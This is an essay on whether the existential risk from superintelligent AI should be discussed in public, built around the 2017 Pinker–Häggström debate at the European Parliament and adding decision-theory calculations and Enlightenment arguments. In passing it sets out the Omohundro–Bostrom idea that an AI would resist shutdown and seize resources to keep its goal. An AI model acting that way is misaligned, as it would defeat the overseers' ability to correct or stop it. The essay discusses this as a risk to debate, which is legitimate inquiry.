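# Should the existential risk from superintelligent AI be discussed in public? The arguments for and against

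## What is the dispute, and how did it begin?

Some researchers believe that a future artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. People who agree about the size of this danger can still disagree about whether researchers should warn the general public. Opponents of public warnings argue that they frighten people, distract them from better-established dangers or even make the danger from AI worse. Supporters argue that a danger that may be real should be discussed openly, and that scientists who keep quiet about it betray the openness on which science depends. The two sides met in October 2017, when the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker and the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström took part in the same debate at the European Parliament in Brussels.

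### The claim about superintelligence

*Superintelligence* means an AI that clearly exceeds humans across the whole range of abilities we call intelligence, so a program that excels only at chess does not qualify. Häggström used the word this way in his chapter of *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), the report by Bentley, Brundage and colleagues that followed the debate. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term excludes a catastrophe from which people fully recover, even if it kills millions. *Alignment* is the task of giving an AI system goals that match what people want. Häggström splits it into a technical problem (how to get the chosen goals into the machine) and an ethical one (which goals to choose, and who gets to choose them).

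The claim at issue is that developers may one day build a superintelligence, that its goals may differ from ours, and that we may then be unable to stop it. Häggström supports the first step by arguing that evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way of arranging matter to think, so better arrangements should exist, and a computer could in principle simulate one. He cited a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, whose median guess for human-level AI was 2050, with answers scattered across the century and beyond. For the other steps he relies on a theory that he credits to Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine may pursue a trivial goal. In Bostrom's thought experiment, an AI that runs a paperclip factory turns the whole planet into paperclips. The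 theory also holds that almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay switched on, gather resources and keep its goal unchanged, because these help it achieve that goal. A machine could therefore resist being switched off even if nobody programmed it to. The theory is far from settled, and Häggström himself calls it tentative in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*.

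Pinker and Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, both rejected the claim, but they disputed different steps. Bentley denied that superintelligence will ever exist. He argued in his chapter that intelligence grows only when new problems force it to, and that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed structure. He added that testing may take exponentially longer as a system gets cleverer. A machine that sorts objects by a hundred features, each with ten possible values, faces 10¹⁰⁰ possible cases. Pinker denied that a superintelligence would be dangerous, in an essay for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. Humans have both intelligence and an urge to dominate, he wrote, but a designed mind need not have the urge. He also rejected the scenario in which a machine wrecks the world by single-mindedly pursuing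 a goal we gave it. In his view, this scenario requires engineers gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI but idiotic enough to put it in charge untested, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand what its makers meant.

These reasons are weaker than their confident tone suggests. Bentley relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no algorithm beats all others on all problems. Häggström (2018), in *A spectacularly uneven AI report*, replied that the theorem applies to a world with no structure at all, which ours is not, and that no engineer tests any product on every possible input. Pinker's point about dominance does not apply to the paperclip machine, which would seek power only as a means. Pinker made a stronger case in a later essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He pointed to the culture of safety in advanced societies, where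 deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their peaks in the early twentieth century. But he also explained that governments and engineers achieved this by learning from accident statistics. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Häggström quotes, calls learning from mistakes "a terrible strategy" when a mistake could end the world.

### The Brussels workshop

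The Parliament's panel for Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA) hosted the event on 19 October 2017 under the title "Should we fear the future? Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?". María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish member of the liberal group, chaired it. Boucher (2017), in *Will artificial intelligence really improve our lives?*, announced it as a debate on "rational optimism" in which Pinker would give the keynote lecture and four panellists would respond on AI.

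*Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) summarised the day for the Parliament. Pinker used long-run measurements of human wellbeing to argue that humanity is making progress and has every reason to be optimistic about the future in general. Bentley said that AI is good at specific tasks and will never have the general intelligence it would need to threaten humanity. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, wanted careful thought about how to shape the technology to do the most good. Häggström argued that severe harm demands attention even though its probability may be small and is poorly understood. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, from Mainz, proposed replacing the contest between optimism and pessimism with rational risk management, supported by international cooperation and a global code of ethics.

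In the discussion, Bentley said of superintelligence, "It's entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge" (Häggström's transcription from the video). Pinker wondered why anyone would program a machine to preserve itself at all costs, and said, "don't build such stupid systems!" Häggström (2017) admitted in *The AI meeting in Brussels last week*, a blog post he wrote four days later, that Pinker's remark had annoyed him somewhat, since he had explained about twenty minutes earlier why self-preservation would probably emerge without anybody programming it.

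According to Häggström, Pinker objected in this discussion to raising the subject at all. Pinker reportedly said that the public already has nuclear war and climate change to worry about, and that one more global danger may overwhelm people and make them give up on the future. Häggström's chapter places the remark at 11:51:40 on the clock visible in the recording, but the wording is Häggström's, and he was Pinker's opponent that day. A second critic, Häggström's friend Björn Bengtsson, also watched the video. In *Pinker is dangerous*, Bengtsson (2017) lists "fatalism and cynicism" among Pinker's themes, but as part of Pinker's explanation of why intellectuals and journalists deny progress, which is a different point.

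Pinker's *Globe and Mail* essay provides better support. In it he wrote that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He argued that listing climate change and nuclear war alongside exotic scenarios dilutes the sense of urgency, and that people who conclude that humanity is finished will see no reason to sacrifice anything for it. So Häggström's report of the remark is probably fair in substance, whatever the exact words were. Häggström answered the remark by asking what silence would mean if the risk is real, and what it would mean if it is not.

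The four panellists then expanded their positions into chapters, and the European Parliament published the collection on 26 March 2018. In the foreword, Giménez Barbat sided with Bentley, warned politicians against legislating for problems that do not exist, and gave the superintelligence that inevitably turns on humanity as an example of an exaggerated fear. Pinker contributed no chapter, but within days of publication he recommended Bentley's in particular, as Häggström noted with some astonishment. Pinker also endorsed the whole collection, although one of its contributors spends several pages attacking his arguments by name. Boucher (2018), in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*, quoted him on 11 April calling it a "superb collection, from real experts".

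### What keeping quiet can mean

People who argue about silence often mean different things by it, and a reason that justifies one kind of silence may be far too weak to justify another.

*Suppression* means preventing others from speaking by law, contract, dismissal or threat. Pinker himself uses the example of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was jailed for his pacifist opinions during the First World War.

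*Withholding* is not telling the public what one knows or believes about a danger. Häggström saw reasons for it in *On Tegmark's Life 3.0* (2017), a post he published eight days after the workshop. He admitted that he doubted the standard assurance that superhuman AI would not arrive within the next few years, and speculated that Tegmark might privately share his doubts and have chosen not to say so. He could see good reasons for keeping a low profile. A speaker on a strange topic needs to seem sober, and panic would be useless if the breakthrough were so close, because a few years would hardly be enough to solve alignment. He added that perhaps these reasons should have stopped him from writing the post.

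He later found a stronger reason for speaking openly. Häggström (2024), in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough*, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of alignment research who now thinks the problem is so hard that humanity will probably not survive it. Häggström had once thought that Yudkowsky could have shown more humility, given how demoralising his message was for people still working on the problem. He changed his mind because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and the field needs every informed judgement it can get. An expert who hides a grim view to protect morale helps to build a false consensus that the problem is manageable, and a developer who trusts that consensus might release an unsafe AI that had looked safe in the laboratory. Häggström thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident but still wants him to state his views.

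*Restraint* is choosing to give a danger little public attention, without hiding anything or stopping anyone. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), urged this restraint with the words "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but want the debate to concentrate on who is accountable for the AI systems people build and use, and to spend less time on human-level AI and the far future.

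In his published essay, Pinker asks for restraint but proposes no ban, penalty or secrecy. He wants writers and scientists to rank threats soberly, treat the genuine ones as problems to solve, and stop "moaning that we're doomed". Elsewhere he describes himself as an outspoken civil libertarian who worries about threats to free speech. In June 2020 he debated the existential risk from AI with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on such risks, which suggests he does not want the subject closed. Häggström therefore makes Pinker's position sound somewhat more severe than it is in print when he treats the Brussels remark as advice to keep quiet. Pinker also concedes that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real". He recommends restraint about AI because he has looked at the danger and thinks it imaginary,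 a 21st-century version of the millennium bug. He does not want silence about climate change or nuclear war, which he thinks call for immense effort.

Warning people about a danger is different from telling them how to create it. Announcing that an engineered virus could cause a pandemic is less risky than publishing its genetic sequence with laboratory instructions. Similarly, a warning that a badly aligned superintelligence could kill everyone differs from a working design for one. A risk that arises from spreading true information is usually called an *information hazard*, and instructions carry far more of this risk than warnings do. The paperclip story, for example, doesn't explain how to build the machine it describes. One can therefore want dangerous technical details kept secret and still want the danger itself discussed in public. Pinker and Häggström disagree about public discussion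 of the danger, and neither was asking to publish technical designs.

### From 2017 to 2026

In 2017 even people who took the danger seriously mostly placed it decades away, and Bentley told a parliamentary audience that each AI system did one narrow job. Now, in late 2026, a single model can hold a conversation, write software and prove new theorems. The argument has also spread beyond academia, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that it now appears in interviews, blogs and podcasts. Stuart Russell has since told members of the European Parliament that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control", as reported in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. In the lecture *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"), Häggström (2025) ranks AI as more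 urgent than climate change. In September 2026 a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, warned in public that the technology could cause human extinction. Anyone who now recommends restraint in discussing the risk is addressing a public that has already heard the warning, some of it from people who helped to build the systems.

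## Should we discuss the risk whether or not it is real?

Häggström's answer to Pinker fills one paragraph of the blog post he published on 23 October 2017. He grants that there may be something to the worry about overwhelming people. But he says we can't judge it until we separate two possibilities, that the danger from superintelligence is real and that it is spurious. At the end he adds the situation most of us are in, which is not knowing. Set out in steps, the two-case argument that Häggström gives is this:

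1. The risk of an AI catastrophe is either real or spurious.
2. If the risk is spurious, "of course we should not waste time and effort on discussing such risk". We could see that already, so the point about overwhelming the public adds nothing.
3. If the risk is real, Pinker is recommending that we "simply ignore a threat that may kill us all". Surviving the nuclear threat and solving the climate crisis would do us much less good if an AI catastrophe came next.
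4. If we are unsure, we should "openly discuss the problem" and so try to find out whether the risk is real.
5. Therefore the worry about overwhelming people gives us no good reason for silence.

Häggström also says that silence about a real risk sits badly with Enlightenment values, but the argument can stand without that charge.

This argument implies that we should speak about the risk if it is real and keep quiet if it is spurious, so it does not prove that speaking is right whatever the facts are. For anyone who is unsure whether the risk is real, the case for speaking depends entirely on the claim that uncertainty calls for open discussion.

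Some people are sure the risk is not real. Bentley's chapter in the collection by Bentley and colleagues treats superintelligent AI as plain fiction. If he is right, the argument ends at step 2.

There is also a good deal of middle ground between "real" and "spurious". The argument works only if "real" means that superintelligence would have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe unless people act to prevent it, and "spurious" means that the chance is negligible. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, distinguish denialists, who dismiss the dangers of AI altogether, from sceptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. Pinker now looks more like a sceptic. AI does pose real dangers, according to the summary that heads *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), though "doomerism" could backfire. In the letter, addressed to a well-known American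 blogger who takes the extinction risk seriously, he still calls most of the doomer scenarios preposterous.

### If the risk is spurious

Even a person who knows that the risk is spurious may have a good reason to discuss it. They would have no reason to warn anyone, but if many people believe in the risk, they can explain why those people are wrong. Pinker has done this for years. He wrote about the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), and four days later the magazine *Skeptic* released a podcast interview with him, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026).

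Häggström's treatment of this case has a more serious fault. He sets aside the harm of a groundless warning on the grounds that we wouldn't issue one if we knew it was groundless. But when we don't know whether the danger is real, we may issue a warning and frighten people for nothing, and that possibility counts against speaking.

In his *Globe and Mail* essay, Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophes can themselves be catastrophic. He therefore rejects the idea that more attention to existential risks can only help and would at worst lead to some unnecessary precautions. Sommer (2004) gave a similar warning about asteroids in a dissertation on how governments should deal with the threat of an impact. He complained that analysts pay lip service to low probability and then concentrate on the size of the disaster, and he concluded that they often treat uncertain costs as if they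 did not exist. Anyone who argues that we should discuss the risk whether or not it is real, without considering the harm a false alarm could do, makes the same mistake.

### If the risk is real

Häggström equates silence with ignoring the threat. But Pinker's remark in Brussels was about what to tell the general public, and a lot of work on the threat could continue in private. Astronomers can search for asteroids without alarming anyone, and alignment researchers could continue their experiments without talking to newspapers. Pinker didn't propose this, but someone who thinks the danger is real could propose it.

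Some versions are milder. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, from the American think tank Brookings, recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent risks from AI, and welcomes the turn away from existential risk at a summit in Paris. But Brookings also considers it crucial that policymakers understand the existential threat, because they will need safety measures as AI approaches human intelligence.

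How much experts can achieve without public discussion depends on what the problem requires. In his 2024 essay on optimism and pessimism, Häggström distinguishes the hope that researchers will solve the technical problem of alignment from the hope that humanity will collectively decide not to build an AI that might wipe it out. Researchers can work on the technical problem in private, and it isn't obvious that a worried public would help them. But a collective decision not to build such an AI means curbing a race between companies or nations, where each has less reason to hold back if it believes that the others won't. It is hard to see how a small group of experts could bring that about in private.

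Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a 2015 interview in which the computer scientist Michael Littman compared designing specific safety mechanisms for superintelligence to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He was content with people raising awareness and exploring the possibilities early, but thought they should leave the engineering until later. This is nearly the opposite of leaving the danger to experts who work quietly. His comparison is weaker now that researchers have powerful systems to experiment on.

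The claim about silence should therefore be that, if the risk is real, we lose whatever public discussion would have added to the quiet work of experts. That could be a great deal or almost nothing, and the two-case argument contains no evidence about which.

Discussing the risk also does harm when the danger is real. It takes up time and attention, makes some people miserable, and may lead politicians to adopt bad policies in a hurry. Pinker concedes more to Häggström than he needs to when he says that emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. Distress matters even in a real emergency, though very little compared with extinction, and emotions matter a lot if they change what people do. Pinker's main worry was that people who think humanity is finished will stop making sacrifices to save it, and his concession doesn't remove that worry. If warnings did have this effect, it would be worse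 when the danger was real, because we would lose people's help when we needed it.

### Dangers that nobody can avert

The two-case argument also leaves out a danger that is real but unstoppable. Researchers argued about such a case in February 2003, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Denver. Geoffrey Sommer, then at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, asked what a government should do if scientists found an asteroid that was certain to wipe us out. He said that "ignorance for the populace is bliss" if nobody can intercept the object or move people out of its way, because it makes no sense to add the social costs of panic and overreaction (Amos 2003, *Preparing for The Big One*, BBC News).

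Given his assumptions, Sommer has a point. A warning that can't reduce the damage does only harm, at least if the sole purpose of warnings is to reduce damage. Häggström accepted much the same reasoning in October 2017, when he wrote that panic would be useless if superhuman AI were only a few years away. But Sommer seems to have gone further at the meeting. The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'* also quotes him as saying that when a problem is highly uncertain, there is "an opportunity to spin the problem to avoid global panic". That is a much worse idea, because if we are uncertain, we don't yet know that nothing can be done.

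Lee Clarke, a sociologist of disasters at Rutgers University, told the same meeting that he would want to know, and that it wasn't up to "some bureaucrat" to keep it from him. People may want to know about a disaster even if they can't prevent it. Someone with a year to live, for example, may want to spend it with their children instead of at the office. Clarke also argued that officials who withhold information may lose the public's trust and wreck their own disaster plans, as Space Daily's *The Human Dimensions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003) reported. The same page carried a comment from an exasperated observer in Liverpool, who wrote that Sommer's remarks had caused a crisis of credibility in asteroid research and that conspiracy theorists were gloating that they had been right all along. This is one person's reaction to a few headlines, but the trouble it describes came from talk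 of concealment alone, since nobody had concealed an asteroid.

People also rarely know that a danger is unstoppable. Clark Chapman, an asteroid scientist, said in Denver that given enough time we could push an asteroid off its course. He was less sure about comets, which we might not see until a year or so before they arrive. The uncertainty is greater for AI. Häggström's 2024 essay describes a scale of how hard alignment might be, drawn up by Chris Olah, a safety researcher at Anthropic. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a notoriously difficult problem in computer science, to impossible. Olah advises people to spread their belief over the whole scale and then work to narrow it down, and nobody who does this can say that the problem is certainly hopeless.

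Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence has to be built, so people could decide not to build it even if alignment were impossible. Whether they can make that decision depends partly on whether they think they can, and Häggström fears that undue pessimism about it will be self-fulfilling. He thinks pessimism about the technical problem is less harmful, because researchers would keep studying such an interesting question anyway. An expert who says the catastrophe is inevitable may therefore do damage that a warning of an avoidable danger would not. Sommer's reasoning gives us little reason to keep quiet about AI, but it does give us a reason to be careful about calling the danger unstoppable.

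### If we do not know

The third situation matters most in practice, and Philip Boucher, who organised the Parliament's collection, agrees with Häggström about it. In his introduction, Boucher wrote that until we know more about the effects of AI and our capacity to respond to them, we need spaces in which to observe, reflect and debate. He added that no discipline has a monopoly on wisdom.

That sounds right, but some kinds of discussion are bad ways to find out what is true. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, and Pinker declined. He called formal debates before a voting audience "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He said they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward the best put-downs, and their results depend on who attends. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that such debates are bad for seeking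 truth. He said he had wanted one because he considered Pinker's public writing dishonourable and would have enjoyed watching him squirm.

The open letters they exchanged were more useful, because Alexander could compare Pinker's published forecasts with what happened next. In 2022 the two had joined an online dispute about why language models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander expected bigger models to fix this, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could answer the trophy question. In 2023 Pinker said that a chatbot couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

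Alexander is hardly a neutral judge, and he chose the quotations. But anyone can look them up, and they count heavily against Pinker's expectation that AI would soon stop getting cleverer. They tell us much less about whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals. I take this to be roughly what open discussion can do

: settle one part of a disagreement at a time, and slowly.

Discussion can also fail. In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, Häggström (2019) recommended an essay by the existential-risk scholar Phil Torres that attacks Pinker's scholarship, and added that he used to think Pinker honest and trustworthy. A reader replied under the post that the essay seemed to have backfired. Judging by the first part of the essay's comment thread, the reader wrote, people mostly dismissed Torres as a nitpicking troublemaker and became more attached to Pinker's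 view. This is only one reader's impression, but it suggests that more argument doesn't always bring people closer to the truth.

If specialists try to settle among themselves whether the risk is real before telling the public, they may never reach a moment when the answer is clear. Häggström's posts from October 2017 discuss Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which covers the reasons experts give for thinking that human-level AI is decades away: they don't know how to build it, they find it very hard to get today's systems to do anything impressive, and they see every day how stupid those systems are. Yudkowsky argues that all this could still be true a year or two before the breakthrough. Experts who wait for certainty before they speak might therefore wait too long.

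### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Pinker has a more basic objection to this way of thinking. Risk assessments "fall apart", he wrote in 2018, when they deal with very improbable events in complex systems. We can't replay history thousands of times and count how often the world ends, so a probability of .01 or .00001 is only "a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Statistics of past wars or cyberattacks don't help much, because the most extreme events are too few to fit a reliable curve to. He also expects the guesses to be too high, since people remember vivid and frightening things, and commentators seem serious when they predict disaster and complacent when they don't.

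Pinker later also argued that people who worry about AI pile one dubious assumption on another, which "exponentiates our ignorance with each link in the chain". He said this in a dialogue with the writer Richard Hanania, which Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes.

The objection became topical in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asks, "Why not just make up a number and call it P(doom)?" In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support the figure, yet it sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which shows how easily such a forecast can change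 when people repeat it.

Pinker is right about where these numbers come from, and arithmetic supports his complaint about chains. People who differ moderately about each step will differ far more about the conclusion. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and that each has the same probability given the ones before it. If that probability is 90 per cent, the catastrophe has a 59 per cent chance. At 50 per cent it has a 3 per cent chance, and at 10 per cent it has a chance of one in 100,000.

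But an unknown probability isn't necessarily small, though Pinker writes of "minuscule or unknown probabilities" as if the two were much alike. We can't know that the risk is one in a million any more than we can know that it is 10 per cent, so someone who recommends silence because the risk is tiny is also reporting subjective confidence. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy make a related point, that "hard to predict" doesn't mean "impossible to prepare for". Their reply to the objection about chains is less convincing. They say that AI is already harmful and gets more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated, which may be true, but the objection was about extinction.

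The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has a more practical response. He splits the risk into four probabilities and combines them as

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

This is the probability that one condition holds, at least one of two others holds, and a fourth does not. The middle part allows for more than one route to disaster, and each additional route raises the total probability. Since nobody knows the four values, Bengio suggests polling experts and averaging the result over their answers.

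Averaging experts' estimates gives us a usable number, though not necessarily a trustworthy one. If nine experts put the risk at one in 10,000 and a tenth puts it at 50 per cent, the average is about 5 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from one person. If Pinker is right that alarming guesses tend to be too high, the average will be too high as well. We should treat such figures as a rough guide to what informed people believe.

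### How likely must the danger be?

To decide whether to speak, we only need to know whether the probability is above or below the point at which speaking becomes worthwhile. The following calculation shows how to find that point. Its numbers are invented, and neither Pinker nor Häggström has proposed it.

Compare public discussion plus quiet expert work with quiet expert work alone, and let

- *p* be the probability that the risk is real;
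- *L* be the loss if the catastrophe happens;
- *m* be the amount by which public discussion cuts the chance of catastrophe, beyond what quiet work achieves, if the risk is real;
- *C* be the cost of public discussion, which we pay in either case;
- *F* be the extra cost if the warning turns out to be a false alarm.

The expected benefit of speaking is *p·m·L*. The expected cost is *C*, plus *F* multiplied by the probability 1 − *p* that the risk is spurious. So speaking is better when

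*p·m·L* > *C* + (1 − *p*)·*F*.

Moving everything that contains *p* to the left gives *p*·(*mL* + *F*) > *C* + *F*, and the break-even probability is therefore

*p\** = (*C* + *F*) / (*mL* + *F*).

Now let *L* = 1,000,000, *C* = 50 and *F* = 150, in any unit you like. The break-even point depends heavily on *m*:

| *m* | *mL* | Speak if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 2% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 17% |
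| 0.0001 | 100 | 80% |
| 0.00005 | 50 | never |

In the last row *mL* equals *C*, so speaking breaks even only if the danger is certainly real. If *mL* is below *C*, no probability justifies speaking. Sommer's unstoppable asteroid is the extreme case, with *m* = 0. Clarke would say that the calculation omits the value of knowing the truth, which we could include by subtracting it from *C*. If talking about the danger made a catastrophe more likely, *m* would be negative.

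Two people can agree about AI, and both accept a 10 per cent probability that the risk is real, but differ on whether to speak publicly because they disagree about what public discussion does. If one thinks it would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and the other thinks it would cut it by a tenth of a point, the first should speak and the second should keep quiet.

The calculation also partly answers Pinker's objection to made-up numbers. Both sides of the inequality change in proportion to *p*, so if we are unsure about *p* we can use its average instead of its true value. Whether that average is 10 or 30 per cent doesn't matter if the break-even point is 2 per cent. But it matters a lot if the break-even point is 17 per cent, and Pinker's doubts about the estimates are then hard to dismiss.

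We might also do better to investigate before we speak. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, estimates the worth of research into global catastrophic risks with a standard tool of decision analysis, the expected value of perfect information. It compares the best choice we could make now with the choices we would make if we knew the truth. Take the person in the example who expects a cut of only a tenth of a point. With *p* at 10 per cent, speaking has an expected benefit of 100 and an expected cost of 185, so silence is better. But if this person could first learn the truth, they would speak only if the danger were real, and would then gain 1,000 − 50 = 950. There is a one in ten chance of that, so learning the truth is worth up to 95. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason to investigate quietly first, and Häggström is too quick to conclude from it that we should discuss the risk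 openly.

Real research is slower and less conclusive than this. The Aerospace Corporation's *Planetary Defense* describes the same difficulty with asteroids. Launching a deflection mission early raises the chance that the asteroid was a false alarm, but launching later costs more and makes the consequences of failure worse. Waiting to speak about AI might reduce the chance of a false alarm, but it might also reduce *m*, because there would be less time to act on the warning.

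One might object that *L* should be far larger than a million, since extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. If *L* is large enough, even a tiny *p* and *m* would justify almost any cost. Boslough (2019), writing about asteroids and other catastrophes, notes that some people go further and hold that when the planet's future is at stake, we may spend more on prevention than its probability-weighted benefit.

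But enlarging *L* doesn't settle the matter, because speaking may also do harm on that scale. Suppose that talk about AI distracts people from nuclear weapons, and so raises the chance of an equally terrible nuclear war by some small amount *c*. The expected harm of discussion is then at least *c·L*. Leaving its other downsides aside, speaking is better only if *p·m·L* > *c·L*. *L* cancels, leaving *p·m* > *c*. With *p* at 10 per cent and *m* at 0.001, we should keep quiet if our warnings add more than one in 10,000 to the chance of nuclear catastrophe. This is the most serious form of Pinker's worry about distraction.

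Pinker and Häggström argued mainly about *p*. But the benefit of speaking is proportional to *p* times *m*, so halving either one halves the benefit. Someone who persuades us that the danger is real must therefore still show that telling the public reduces it. Even if the danger is improbable, public discussion might be worthwhile because it could reduce the danger a great deal.

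## Does keeping quiet conflict with scientific openness and Enlightenment values?

In his answer to Pinker, Häggström also accused him of inconsistency, separately from the two-case argument. Häggström wrote that keeping quiet about a real risk seems to "fly straight in the face of" Pinker's belief in scientific and intellectual openness, and in Enlightenment values generally. He thought the same when we are unsure whether the risk is real. The charge is awkward for Pinker because he champions the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that put reason above tradition and authority. His book *Enlightenment Now*, which appeared four months after the Brussels workshop, opens with Immanuel Kant's essay on enlightenment and treats freedom of thought and speech as the movement's foundational demand.

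Pinker could be inconsistent and still be right about keeping quiet, and he could resolve the inconsistency by making an exception for AI. The charge of inconsistency matters to other people only if the silence he recommends violates scientific openness.

### What Kant, Mill and Merton ask for

In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Kant defined enlightenment as our emergence from self-imposed immaturity. People are immature when they have a sound understanding but lack the courage to use it without someone else's guidance. He thought that all they need to become enlightened is the freedom to make public use of their reason in all matters.

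Kant uses "public" in an unusual sense here. People use their reason publicly when they write as scholars for the whole reading world, and privately when they speak as holders of a post. Kant accepted quite tight restrictions on the private use. For example, a clergyman must teach his congregation what his church believes, because he teaches on its orders. But as a scholar he may criticise the doctrine in print, and Kant says he even has a calling to publish his carefully tested thoughts about its errors.

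Kant would therefore condemn suppressing a scholar who warns the reading public about AI, though he would let a company tell its spokesman what to say at a press conference. He also scorned guardians who keep people helpless and then point out how dangerous it is to walk alone. That criticism applies more closely to Pinker, whose worry that one more danger may overwhelm the public is a judgement about what other adults can cope with. But the calling Kant describes is to share carefully tested thoughts, so a scholar who has tested the claim about superintelligence and found it unconvincing has no calling to spread it.

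John Stuart Mill gave fuller reasons for openness in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). An opinion we silence may be true, and we can rule this out only by assuming that we are infallible. It may be false and still contain part of the truth. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice and may forget what it means. So Mill would want people to hear the case for the danger even if Pinker is right that the danger is imaginary, because otherwise they wouldn't know why the case fails.

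Mill also had a reply to anyone who recommends silence because of a belief's effects. Some of his contemporaries shielded religious doctrines from criticism as useful, whether or not they were true. Mill answered that "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", and needs discussion as much as the opinion does. The same applies to harmfulness. We can't find out whether warnings about AI do harm without discussing them, and it's hard to do that for long without discussing whether they are true.

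Mill argued mainly against suppression, and he knew that opinions can be suppressed without a law. He wrote that social intolerance kills no one but leads people to disguise their opinions. In June 2021 Häggström described a modern case. Early in 2020 *The Lancet* published an article in which prominent scientists condemned as conspiracy theories suggestions that covid-19 did not have a natural origin. In Häggström's account, the idea that the virus had leaked from a laboratory was more or less taboo in respectable company for the rest of the year, although probably nobody knew for certain where it came from. Two articles by journalists helped to break the taboo in 2021, and Häggström put the probability of a leak at 55 per cent. Even someone who thinks that figure far too high can regret the lost year, because knowing how one pandemic began can help prevent the next.

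In a 1942 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described the norms that scientists hold each other to. One, which he called "communism", is that discoveries belong to the scientific community and that whoever makes them must share them. Merton thought the eighteenth-century physicist Henry Cavendish fell short of this norm by leaving important work unpublished, and that his modesty, though admirable in a person, was out of place in a scientist. Another norm, organised scepticism, requires scientists to suspend judgement until they have the evidence and to examine every belief by the same empirical and logical standards, including beliefs that a church or a state would rather protect.

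Merton's norm of communal sharing forbids scientists to withhold findings, so a laboratory breaks it if it finds evidence that its systems are escaping control and keeps that evidence to itself. But the norm requires scientists to share findings mainly with other scientists, who can check them, and doesn't oblige anyone to alarm the public. Organised scepticism entitles Pinker to ask for evidence before he believes in the danger, but not to stop others from discussing it, since scientists can hardly examine a claim together if they think it improper to raise it.

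### The prize question of 1780

The leading figures of the Enlightenment disagreed about whether ordinary people should hear the truth, though Häggström wrote as if everyone knew what Enlightenment values require here. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle liked to say that if he held all the truths in his hand, he would take care not to open it, since a single truth had led Galileo to the prisons of the Inquisition. *Do the People Benefit from Being Deceived?* (Décultot, 2023) quotes the mathematician Jean d'Alembert's reply, in a March 1770 letter to Frederick the Great of Prussia. D'Alembert wrote that philosophers who open the hand too suddenly are fools and lose their fists, but those who keep it shut fail mankind. He recommended opening the fingers cautiously, one after the other.

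Frederick was less hopeful. He wanted to fight fanaticism, but he thought most people would always believe in marvels, and he approved of Roman politicians who used omens to calm a riot. Later that year he asked what anyone would gain by correcting a man whose illusions make him happy.

In September 1777 d'Alembert suggested that Frederick's Academy of Sciences in Berlin offer a prize for the best essay on whether it can be useful to deceive the people. The king imposed the question on the academicians. The final question was whether the people benefit from deception, either by being led into new errors or by being kept in the errors they already have. The contest attracted 42 essays, more than any other the Academy held in that century. The Academy split the prize equally between Rudolf Zacharias Becker, who answered no, and Frédéric de Castillon, who answered yes.

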